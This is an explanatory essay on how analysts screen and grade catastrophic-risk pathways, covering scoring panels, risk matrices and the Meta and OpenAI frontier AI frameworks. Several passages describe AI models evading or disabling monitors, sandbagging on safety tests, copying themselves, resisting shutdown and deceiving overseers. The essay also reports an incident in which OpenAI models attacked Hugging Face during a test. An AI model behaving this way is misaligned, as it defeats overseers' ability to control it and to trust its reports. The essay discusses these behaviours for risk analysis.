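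Analysts usually call a catastrophe irreversible if the survivors could never rebuild, not simply because people died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a catastrophe as non-existential if people survive, keep or can restore enough of what a civilisation needs, and can still direct their own future. Recovery doesn't have to reproduce today's institutions or technologies. In an irreversible collapse, people may remain alive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation.

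Irreversibility deserves a separate grade because the size of a harm and its permanence can vary independently. The world recovered from the 1918 influenza, whereas a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove might kill far fewer people and last for centuries. The MIT study's scale explicitly mentions reversibility only under environmental damage, where harm rises from "minor, reversible" to "irreversible habitat damage". For other types of catastrophe, the grade alone doesn't show whether people could recover.

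Grading irreversibility separately also helps people choose between precautions. Better hospitals or spare transformers may be worth as much as prevention if people can repair the harm, but if the harm is irreversible, nearly everything depends on stopping the pathway before it finishes.

### The "instantaneous or irremediable" test

Meta and OpenAI both combine speed and permanence in one criterion. An outcome meets it if people feel the harms as soon as it occurs, or if the harms are inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy them. An outcome fails only if its harms are delayed and can feasibly be remedied.

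| | People can remedy the harm | Nobody can remedy the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | Passes: a cyberattack stops a country's payments until staff restore the records | Passes: a nuclear exchange destroys several cities |
| **Gradual** | Fails: online propaganda slowly reduces trust in elections | Passes: an incurable infection spreads for years before anyone falls ill |

Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may not meet all its criteria, for example because they "unfold gradually" or people can partly remedy them. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to safety and integrity processes outside the framework.

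The wording leaves some cases open. If doctors could save only half the victims of a pandemic, the harm would be partly remediable. "Feasible" could also mean feasible for one company or for governments acting together in an emergency. Analysts who use the test should specify who would carry out the remedy and how long they would have.

### Slow institutional decay

In one hypothetical pathway, courts, ministries and newspapers give more of their work to AI systems over thirty years. Staff gradually lose the ability to check the results, and the public stops trusting them. A financial crisis then brings down institutions that would once have survived it.

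*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In the more familiar decisive scenario, an extremely powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe. In an accumulative scenario, smaller disruptions weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust, and worsen one another until they cause an irreversible collapse.

The severity grade depends heavily on the scale. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so the pathway might not qualify if most people survived under a bad government. On the MIT study's scale, a breakdown of democratic institutions with an authoritarian takeover is a 4, and global democratic collapse is a 5.

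Whether a pathway passes the test for irremediable harm depends on when the harm is judged. In year five, a parliament could still order ministries to keep enough trained staff to check the AI systems. By year thirty, there may be nobody left who could train new staff. An analyst who looks only at the early damage will conclude that it is gradual and repairable and fail the pathway, but if the analyst waits until the damage is clearly irremediable, the pathway will pass too late for the result to help.

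*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence over society, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that a slow decline of this sort could still matter for policy now, because near-term choices may determine whether it becomes inevitable. The analyst should therefore estimate when the last feasible remedy will disappear, which may be decades before the worst harm arrives.

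### Loss of control

For chemical, biological and cyber risks, Meta describes a harmful outcome and works back to the model. For loss of control, it treats the failure of a control mechanism as the outcome, because it thinks that many of the eventual harms, and their timing, may be impossible to foresee. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

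Meta currently tracks two such failures, which it chose because many different routes to disaster pass through them. In the first, a developer can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, perhaps because new capabilities appear faster than staff can test for them or because the model behaves differently in tests. In the second, a developer can no longer monitor a model in use because the model has disabled the monitors or learned to evade them.

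This approach gives researchers something to test, but it grades severity in the middle of the causal chain. Meta assumes in a footnote that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because no AI system can be expected to perform as intended forever. That claim about likelihood is open to dispute, since a system outside human control might break down before it did much damage.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why Meta's definition of loss of control includes "no feasible way to regain". In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped, so it had no monitoring running on it. OpenAI later made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. A control had failed and outsiders suffered a real attack, but OpenAI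 could still stop its models, so the incident did not meet Meta's definition. It is evidence that such failures happen, but weak evidence of how often one would end in catastrophe.

Meta also describes a slower version, in which organisations grow more dependent on AI until their staff can no longer understand or override its decisions. Meta lists this among the outcomes it can't yet measure rigorously.

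### Should a screen leave out slow catastrophes?

Critics object that a screening rule with a speed criterion can exclude a disaster because it happens gradually. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's policy covers only specific, measurable threats that meet all five of its criteria. Kasirzadeh's argument strengthens the objection, because small harms that look manageable one at a time may together lead to collapse.

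The companies reply that slow harms need different institutions. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, saying that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company bans the use of its products for political manipulation and says it supports laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revised policy as a whole, with several praising its clearer risk categories and others voicing concern.

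The reply is partly right. A company can prevent a sudden attack by withholding one dangerous model, but this will do little about a decline that depends on thousands of employers, officials and voters using many different models. Legislators and courts can act on such a decline and may have years to watch it and correct mistakes.

But this only works if somebody takes on the job while the remedy is still available. An outsider can't tell from Meta's reference to "other processes" who is watching for institutional decay or what would make them act. A pathway that fails only the speed test should therefore go on a separate list, with a named body responsible for it and an estimate of how long a remedy will remain feasible.

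## Gathering the scores and combining them

Few people know enough to grade a whole pathway, so analysts usually ask a panel. They then have to combine the grades across panelists and across the three criteria. Their choices at either stage can determine which pathways researchers go on to study.

### How horizon scanners collect scores

Horizon scanners have published an unusually detailed procedure. William Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge, and colleagues have used it since 2009 to look for new issues that could affect wildlife conservation. It grew out of the Delphi technique, in which participants answer anonymously and then revise their answers. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) applied it to bioengineering, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise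 with a larger group. Both scans looked for issues that were plausible, novel and likely to have a large impact, which is close to the three criteria for pathways.

| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from the UK and US | 38, from six continents |
| Issues on the long list | 70 | 83 |
| Scale for each issue | 1 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,000, with no two scores the same |
| Issues on the short list | 34 | 41 |
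| Issues on the final list | 20 | 20 |

Each participant submitted two to five issues. The issues had to be about equally specific, because a broad issue contains many narrow ones and tends to score higher than any of them. Wintle and colleagues sent participants an example written at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research", meaning research that can both help and harm people, was too broad, and a single symposium about pausing one kind of dual-use experiment was too narrow. Changes in how governments regulate that kind of experiment were about right.

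Participants then scored every issue in private. People use a 1,000-point scale differently, so the organisers converted each score $x$ into a z-score,

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of that participant's scores and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose two participants both average 500, and both give an issue 600. If the first has a standard deviation of 50, the 600 becomes a z-score of 2, which is strong support. If the second has a standard deviation of 250, it becomes 0.4. The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score and kept roughly the top half. In 2017, participants could also rescue an issue that was about to go, and they saved two this way.

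Before the workshop, participants investigated several issues that other people had submitted. In 2020 the organisers called these investigators "cynics" and asked whoever had proposed an issue to keep quiet until at least three others had spoken. After about ten minutes of discussion on each issue, everyone scored it again, still in private and without trying to reach a consensus.

The second round of scoring changed the rankings a lot in 2020. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues credit the discussion, which probably explains most of the change. But 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop, and their absence may explain some of it. The change also doesn't show that the later scores were more accurate.

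Kemp and colleagues also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Four of the pair's nine proposals reached the final list, compared with about a quarter of all issues. This is encouraging, but nine ordinary proposals would do at least as well by luck about one time in seven.

### One score for three questions

Participants in both scans gave each issue a single score for "suitability", which was meant to reflect plausibility, novelty and impact together. A score of 600 could therefore mean that an issue was nearly certain but familiar, or that it was far-fetched but would have a huge impact. Each participant in effect combined the criteria by their own rule, and nobody could work out those rules afterwards.

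Kemp and colleagues considered asking for three separate scores but decided against it, because they expected little benefit from the extra work and wanted to keep the results comparable with those of 2017. With 83 issues, each participant would have had to give 249 scores instead of 83. This is a fair reason for a scan that produces a list of topics to discuss. An analyst who screens a dozen pathways has less reason to use a single score, which leaves critics no recorded plausibility grade to dispute.

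Participants did report separately whether they had already heard of each issue, but this measures unfamiliarity, not counterfactual novelty. Even by this measure, the final 2020 list was not very new, since on average 69% of participants had heard of each issue.

In 2017, the familiarity test led Wintle and colleagues to leave out the extreme risks posed by small groups with malicious intent, because bioengineers already discussed them widely. They stressed that they hadn't judged the omitted issues less important. The choice makes sense for a scan of emerging issues, but an analyst who used the same procedure to look for catastrophes could exclude one of the strongest candidates at the start.

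### How far the scorers agreed

Wintle and colleagues measured how similarly participants ranked the issues in the first round. On Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, the panel scored 0.150. The highest correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.463, but the median was 0.112, so a typical pair ranked the issues very differently. Wintle and colleagues describe the agreement as "substantial" and highly significant. The significance test shows that chance alone is a poor explanation, but "substantial" seems generous for a W of 0.150.

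A panel's average can still be fairly stable, because much of the individual variation cancels out. The study compared 210 pairs of participants, which implies 21 score sheets. With a typical correlation of about 0.11, a standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

$$\frac{21 \times 0.11}{1 + 20 \times 0.11} \approx 0.72$$

This is roughly the correlation to expect between the panel's average scores and those of a second panel of 21 similar people. For panels of five, the same formula gives only 0.38. The calculation does not measure errors that both panels would share, for instance because all their members had read the same papers.

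Organisers also have to choose between the mean and the median. Suppose three participants give issue X z-scores of 2.5, −0.4 and −0.5, and give issue Y 0.4 each. X has the higher mean (0.53 against 0.40) but the lower median (−0.4 against 0.4). One enthusiast can therefore lift an issue onto the list if organisers use the mean. The median limits this, but it also gives a lone dissenter hardly any influence, even if they are the only participant who knows the subject.

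In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 26 participants scored 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and impact. The organisers turned each person's scores into ranks and picked the 15 issues with the best median rank after the workshop. Ranks use only the order of the scores, so this avoids the assumption behind z-scores that a gap of 100 points means the same everywhere on a person's scale. The organisers also sent out the list in three different orders, because people get tired and score the last items carelessly. To avoid losing good issues, they let participants argue for any that had ranked too low or were too well known, and one issue survived as a result.

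### Did the flagged issues happen?

*Ten Years On* reviewed what had become of the 15 topics in the 2009 conservation scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a good record, but the review doesn't compare it with how the topics the scanners rejected turned out. If those topics had done equally well, the scoring would have added nothing. The scanners were also checking their own work, and "moderate" is vague enough that they could have graded generously.

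The 2017 bioengineering scan shows how a panel can pick the right topic but misjudge its timing. It listed platform technologies for fighting pandemics among the issues that would matter most after more than ten years. Developers can quickly adapt these platforms to a new disease. Kemp and colleagues note that less than three years later, many candidate COVID-19 vaccines came from platforms that scientists had built for other diseases.

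Later checks also depend on how strictly the checker reads the original issue. The 2016 conservation scan included "artificial superintelligence". Ten years later, William Sutherland and colleagues say the issue has developed rapidly, but their examples are AI tools that identify species, process recordings and draw maps. These tools matter to conservationists, but they aren't superintelligent. The same scan warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years, so the feared harm hasn't happened. A warning that helps people prevent harm can look like a false alarm afterwards, and Sutherland and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether their scans influenced events.

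Scores for catastrophes would be even harder to check in this way, because a panel could grade a hundred pathways perfectly and still see none of them happen in the next decade.

### Combining the three grades

Suppose the panel has agreed on grades from 1 to 5. Pathway A has 2 for plausibility, 2 for novelty and 5 for severity, and pathway B has 3 for each. Which one should the analyst study first?

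| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the grades | 9 | 9 | A tie |
| Multiply the grades | 20 | 27 | B first |
| Gate: require at least 3 on everything | Fails | Passes | Only B survives |
| Multiply, with each severity step worth ten times the last | 2 × 2 × 10⁵ = 400,000 | 3 × 3 × 10³ = 9,000 | A first, by a factor of 44 |
| Leave the grades uncombined | (2, 2, 5) | (3, 3, 3) | No ranking |

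Nobody changed their mind about either pathway between these rows. B beats A or loses to it depending on the arithmetic.

Multiplying the grades can misrank pathways because the grades are ordinal. If the analyst relabelled the top grade 10 instead of 5, the order of the grades would stay the same, but the product for A would rise to 40, putting A ahead of B. Multiplying the original labels treats the step from 1 to 2 as a doubling and the step from 4 to 5 as an increase of a quarter, although the panel never said so. If each severity step stands for ten times as many deaths, both figures are wrong.

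Adding grades also relies on assumptions, though they are sometimes true. If plausibility grades stood for probabilities, and each step on the plausibility and severity scales meant a tenfold increase, the grades would behave like logarithms. Adding them would then be equivalent to multiplying a probability by a death toll. A would get 2 + 5 = 7 and B would get 3 + 3 = 6, so A's expected harm would be ten times B's. (The sum leaves out novelty, which isn't part of the risk.) But a plausibility grade usually isn't a probability, and the analyst can't add grades this way until somebody has defined the size of each step.

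A gate uses only the order of the grades on each criterion, so renaming the grades makes no difference as long as the threshold moves with them. This is an advantage, and developers of AI models use such gates. But strength on one criterion can't make up for weakness on another, so the gate excludes pathway A from the study even though A might kill a hundred times as many people as B.

Gates are also sensitive to small mistakes in the grades. Suppose a pathway deserves exactly 3 on every criterion, and a lone grader has a one-in-five chance of giving each grade as 2 by mistake. The chance that the pathway passes is

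$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

so a pathway that belongs on the list would get there only about half the time.

The remaining option is to publish the three grades side by side, as a profile. An analyst can still rank some pairs this way. Pathway A is graded at least as high on every criterion as a pathway graded (2, 1, 4), so no sensible rule would rank A below it. But in most pairs, as with A and B, each pathway is higher on at least one criterion. If the three grades were independent and never tied, one pathway in a pair would beat the other on all three criteria only a quarter of the time. A profile leaves the other choices to whoever has to spend the money, who may be better placed to judge how much plausibility to give up for extra severity.

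### Why car makers stopped multiplying

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team of engineers goes through a design part by part and asks how each part could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, for how often its cause occurs, and for how hard it is to detect in time. For decades, teams in the car industry multiplied these three ordinal scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and often dealt with the highest numbers first.

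Suppose a brake fault scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and a rattling door panel scores 2, 10 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives 100 for both, although only the brake fault could kill the driver. These products also look more precise than they are, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different values.

In 2019 two trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the VDA in Germany, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the scores with a table. The team looks up its combination of scores and finds a high, medium or low priority for action. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The two bodies had to judge in advance how urgent each combination was, but anyone can read their judgments and object to them. The table also avoids multiplying scores that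 don't obey the rules of arithmetic. It doesn't correct wrong scores, so a team that misjudged the brake fault may still get the wrong priority.

An analyst who screens pathways could write a similar table, or just a rule with an exception. For example, the analyst might study any pathway that scores at least 3 on every criterion, plus any with a severity of 5 and a plausibility of at least 2. This rule would keep both A and B on the list and make explicit that the worst outcomes have a lower threshold.

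### When a risk matrix does worse than chance

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published the best-known critique of risk matrices, which combine a likelihood grade and a consequence grade into one rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of his examples, in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably get the top grade for frequency. The smaller leak is graded negligible in severity, so it is rated a medium risk, while the larger one is rated high. But the machine with the medium rating leaks 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the other.

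Cox's more general results are easiest to see in the smallest possible matrix. Suppose probability and damage each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. The analyst counts a probability or damage above 0.5 as high. A hazard is rated "high" if both are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

Only one kind of comparison is always right. Every "high" hazard has a risk above 0.25 and every "low" hazard has a risk below it, so a high always beats a low. The medium ratings guarantee nothing. A hazard with a probability of 0.9 and damage of 0.1 is "medium" with a risk of 0.09, while one with 0.45 for both is "low" with a risk of about 0.2. If the hazards are spread evenly over the grid, a quarter of them fall in each cell, and the chance that a random pair contains one high and one low is

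$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

For typical matrices, Cox put the share of pairs that people can compare correctly and without ambiguity at less than 10%.

As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, Cox's argument about ranking errors assumes that probability and damage are independent and uniformly distributed. The errors can be worse when the two are correlated, and especially when damage goes up as probability goes down. Suppose that every hazard lies on the line

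$$p = 0.75 - x$$

where $p$ is the probability and $x$ is the damage. The "medium" hazards are then the ones near the ends of the line, with one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, and their risks are all below 0.125. The "low" hazards lie in the middle, with risks between 0.125 and about 0.14. Whenever the matrix gives two hazards different ratings, the one with the higher rating is the smaller risk. Someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

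Eight to Late presents this as happening whenever the correlation is negative, but Cox claims only that it can happen. If the line were $p = 1 - x$, for example, practically every hazard would get "medium", and the matrix would be uninformative but not misleading.

Catastrophic pathways probably do have the troublesome pattern, in which plausibility tends to fall as severity rises, because more things usually have to go wrong to kill a billion people than a thousand. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested the concern on the risk of infection from tainted blood, a real case that has this pattern and for which records exist. They confirmed that the problem arises but found its practical scope limited in their data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not let the ratings settle them.

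Cox's comparisons require a true risk to check the ratings against. Many screens have no probabilities, so nobody could count their ranking errors. This makes the errors harder to notice, but it is no reason to think they are rarer.

### How people read the scales

Even a well-built scale can mislead its readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Holly Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The experiments used matrices modelled on the one in the UK's National Risk Register, where each likelihood range is about five times higher than the one below it.

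In the first experiment, some participants saw a standard matrix with two flood risks on it, and others read the same information in a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. People with the standard matrix got 7.60 right on average, and people with the paragraph got 7.21, which was not a significant difference. People with a redesigned matrix, whose cells grew larger towards the top right, averaged 7.75, which was only just significantly better than the paragraph group.

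In the second experiment, some participants saw the steps on the scales labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw them labelled 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each step was five times greater than the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the first set of labels and 10.39 with the second.

The ordinary labels can make a smaller reduction in risk look larger. Suppose one measure moves a risk from 5 to 4, and another moves a different risk from 3 to 1. The second looks like the bigger improvement because it covers two steps. With the other labels, the first measure reduces the risk by 500, from 625 to 125, and the second by only 24, from 25 to 1. People could answer questions about how many times larger one risk was by reading a number off the scale, but the other labels still helped when the researchers left those questions out.

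Most participants were not professional risk managers, and even with the better labels they got about two-fifths of the questions wrong. The result is still useful for designing a scoring sheet. If a severity grade of 4 stands for ten times as many deaths as a 3, the sheet should show the number of deaths next to each grade.

The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, also reports that people prefer changes that move a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A screen with a red, amber and green column could have the same effect, leading a funder to pay for a small improvement that crosses a colour boundary instead of a large one that stays within a colour.

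### Twenty small pathways

A screen looks at pathways one at a time, so it can discard many small risks that are large together. Suppose the analyst rejects twenty independent pathways because each has only a 2% chance of happening. The chance that at least one of them happens is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

Each rejection looked reasonable, but together they excluded a one-in-three chance of catastrophe from consideration. A single pathway with a 5% chance might have stayed on the list and received all the attention.

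The 33% figure assumes that the twenty pathways are independent. If all twenty required the same rare event and always followed from it, they would happen together or not at all, so the chance of at least one would be 2%. If no two could ever happen together, it would be 40%. Real pathways often share links. For example, several routes to a pandemic might need the same laboratory service, and a rule that stopped criminals from using it would block all of them.

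Shared links also matter for choosing safeguards. If one safeguard halved the probability of all twenty pathways, the chance of at least one happening would fall from 33% to about 18%. Eliminating the 5% pathway would reduce the overall risk by at most five percentage points. An analyst who had discarded the twenty pathways would not compare these options.

Before discarding the rejected pathways, the analyst should group them by the links and outcomes they share. A large group should get its own entry and grades, such as "any attack that goes through a commercial laboratory". Most screens have no figure for each pathway, so the analyst can't calculate the 33%, but can still notice that fifteen of twenty rejected pathways go through the same place.

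### Anchors, independence and a watch list

Some of these problems are easy to fix. The simplest remedy is to write down what each grade means before anyone uses it. Here are invented anchors for three of the five grades.

| Grade | Plausibility | Counterfactual novelty | Severity, in a reasonable worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good evidence shows that at least one link would fail | People can already do this as easily and as often | Fewer than 10,000 deaths |
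| 3 | The evidence about the weakest link is mixed | A few well-funded groups can already do this | 100,000 to 1 million deaths |
| 5 | Someone has looked hard for evidence against each link and found little | Nobody could do this without the technology | More than 10 million deaths |

Under the wording for a plausibility of 5, a pathway can't get the top grade just because nobody has examined it. Anchors give people the same question to answer, though they will still disagree about what counts as good evidence, and the grades still won't be measurements.

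Graders should also work separately before they talk. The earlier pathway that deserved 3 on every criterion had a 51% chance of passing the gate. If five people graded it independently, each with the same one-in-five chance of error, and the analyst took the median for each criterion, that chance would rise to about 84%. If the five agreed on their grades first, they might all make the same mistakes, and the chance could be as low as 51% again. This is a good reason to copy the horizon scanners, who keep scores private in both rounds and have the person who proposed an issue speak late.

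The analyst should then publish how far the graders disagreed. Grades of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean and median as 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. But the first set suggests that the panel considers the pathway middling, while the second suggests that two people know of an obstacle that two others haven't heard of or don't believe in. When grades split like this, the analyst should find out what the obstacle is. Kemp and colleagues released all their anonymised score sheets, so other researchers can look for such splits.

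Finally, rejected pathways should go on a watch list, with the reason for each rejection and the evidence that would justify reconsidering it. For the blackout pathway, that evidence might be a demonstration that a cyberattack can destroy large transformers.

The next step for a rejected pathway depends on why it was rejected. Wintle and colleagues left out issues that were too well known, too broad or too improbable. If a pathway is well known, the analyst can check whether someone else is already working on it. The analyst can split a broad pathway into specific chains and grade each one. An improbable pathway has to wait for new evidence. However, Wintle and colleagues admit that such issues can be good candidates for a horizon scan precisely because they seem so remote, and they suggest a separate exercise for them. A watch list of improbable pathways could provide the first entries for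 that exercise, if someone is assigned to reread the list on a fixed date.

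## Where the method is used in catastrophic-risk analysis

AI companies use a screen similar to the horizon scanners' to decide which dangers to test their new models for. The companies have more at stake, because dropping an issue from a horizon scan mainly means that another takes its place on the list. If a danger passes a company's screen, the company may have to delay a release or stop developing a model. It may not test for dangers that fail the screen. Meta and OpenAI have published their criteria and some of their reasoning, so outsiders can follow several of the decisions.

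### From four criteria to five

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It applied these criteria to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. In the 2026 version, Meta explains that the criteria are meant to give staff a framework they can implement and use to make decisions based on evidence. The criteria therefore favour dangers that a company can act on, which may not be the largest.

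OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, replacing a policy from December 2023. The new version drew on Meta's list of four criteria and added a fifth, "measurable". OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it creates a risk that meets all five.

Meta's and OpenAI's lists are more alike than their lengths suggest, because Meta's "plausible" already requires a scenario that people can simulate. A well-supported pathway that nobody can test therefore fails Meta's criteria as implausible and OpenAI's as unmeasurable. OpenAI's label makes clear that the pathway lacks a test.

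Meta's 2026 framework keeps the four criteria and adds loss of control as a third kind of danger. It lists eight catastrophic outcomes, each with one or more threat scenarios.

| Kind of danger | Outcomes | Threat scenarios | One of the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 3 | AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find |
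| Chemical and biological | 3 | 5 | A well-resourced group speeds up the development of a new biological agent |
| Loss of control | 2 | 4 | A model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use |

Meta says it chose the two loss-of-control outcomes because their threat models are more mature and measurable than others. So Meta, too, in effect uses measurability as a fifth criterion, in addition to the four listed.

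It is also unclear whether both outcomes pass the original four gates. In one, a developer can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment. That harm isn't immediate, and it looks remediable as long as the developer can decline to deploy the model. The other is loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation where people cannot feasibly regain control, so the definition already includes the irremediability that the gate is supposed to check.

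### What passing commits a company to

Analysts use the criteria to screen dangers, then screen models by testing how far each one could contribute to the dangers that passed. They don't hold models to thresholds for dangers that failed the first screen.

OpenAI turns the pathway to a biological weapon into a set of tests for its models. The company divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists write tests for the stages, including questions about solving laboratory problems, and other tests check whether a model can use relevant tools itself. Even if a model does well at every stage, a novice might not get through all five with its help, because each stage adds another chance of failure.

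OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow the tests with slower work such as laboratory studies or outside assessments. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, weighs the results and makes a recommendation. Senior leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Test scores alone don't determine the outcome, since OpenAI also relies on what it calls holistic judgment.

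| Level of the model | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | No such level | Release needs no specific safeguards against these scenarios |
| High | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Safeguards must bring the risk down to moderate before release |
| Critical | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Development continues only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |

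OpenAI's first framework also had "low" and "medium" levels. The company removed them in 2025 because it didn't use them in its work. This is a sensible way to choose the number of grades on an ordinal scale, because a decision-maker doesn't need two grades that lead to the same action.

Meta is stricter than OpenAI in one respect. Once a model passes the first set of hacking tests, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and won't deploy it in that form until harder tests are complete, so slow testing delays the release.

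### What happens to a danger that fails

OpenAI puts some of the dangers that fail its criteria into Research Categories, of which there were five in April 2025. Some are there because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. Others cause no severe harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. For example, a model that is "sandbagging" does worse in a safety test than it would in real use, which could make a dangerous model look harmless.

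| Research Category | What OpenAI says it may do |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Find a way round it, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown | Start tracking it |
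| Undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers | Require safeguards that withstand it, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Strengthen safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

These responses make a Research Category more than a list of topics to read about. But the third may start too late. If a model could already copy itself and resist shutdown, OpenAI would need its thresholds and safeguards immediately but would only be starting to design them.

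OpenAI promises to develop the threat models, improve the measurements, share summaries where feasible, and review the latest research "periodically". It doesn't give a date for the next review or describe the evidence that would lead it to promote a category, which are the two most important entries in a watch list.

A developer can also remove a danger from its framework altogether, as happened with persuasion. Meta can likewise put a danger on a research list or handle it through processes outside its framework.

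### How OpenAI used its criteria

OpenAI's 2023 policy tracked four kinds of danger: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a group that combined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The 2025 version kept cybersecurity and the chemical and biological threats, and moved the rest.

| Danger | Before | After | OpenAI's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Part of model autonomy | Tracked | The risk is distinct, plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and has its own tests |
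| AI that acts alone for long periods or copies itself | Part of model autonomy | Research Category | The threat models aren't mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research Category | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | It doesn't fit the criteria |

OpenAI explains each move in a short passage without going through the five criteria one by one, so readers have to work out which criterion was decisive.

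Self-improvement is the hardest to match to the rule. OpenAI worries that AI capabilities could accelerate so quickly that people would struggle to track them. A model would reach the Critical level if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it kept producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. At that speed, the company's current oversight methods might not identify new risks in time.

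This describes a dangerous situation but not a final harm, so an analyst who grades severity by assuming the whole pathway occurs has no death toll or financial loss to grade. OpenAI also calls the risk only "potentially" irremediable, although the criterion doesn't include the word "potentially". By contrast, the definition of autonomous replication includes severe harm, through crimes an AI system commits while maintaining itself, but that danger failed the assessment.

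The decision is still defensible. OpenAI can compare the speed of its research with its speed in 2024, and would be among the first to notice an acceleration. If self-improvement made every other tracked danger arrive sooner, a company would be reckless to wait for a precise estimate of the harm. But OpenAI applied the gate flexibly here, and probably gave the maturity of the tests as much weight as the severity of the outcome.

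For nuclear weapons, OpenAI's reasons relate to two criteria. A group that wanted to build a bomb would need fissile material, specialised equipment and knowledge of ballistics, and a language model can't supply the material, which counts against the pathway's plausibility. The second reason, the secrecy of weapons research, limits what OpenAI can test without making the danger any smaller. Governments can study the subject under classified conditions, and Meta notes that some catastrophic risks can only be assessed properly with the help of government officials.

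The nuclear chain from the earlier sections doesn't appear in either company's framework. OpenAI's nuclear category covers people who use AI to make or obtain a weapon, whereas in the chain, states that already have thousands of weapons act on a false alarm.

### The dispute over persuasion

The change to persuasion was the most disputed. OpenAI bans the use of its products for political manipulation. It says it also continues to study how persuasive its models are and investigates influence operations, in which organised groups try to manipulate public opinion. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for recording where digital content comes from.

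OpenAI doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails, but there are at least three candidates.

- Severe: a distorted election might do enormous damage without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: governments and parties ran propaganda campaigns long before AI, though AI could make them cheaper or larger.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: public trust usually declines slowly, and people can sometimes rebuild it.

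Implausibility is a weaker reason to exclude influence operations, since people already run them. It is harder to judge whether their effects can be measured. Researchers can test whether a model changes volunteers' minds, but such a test doesn't show whether a thousand automated accounts would change the result of an election.

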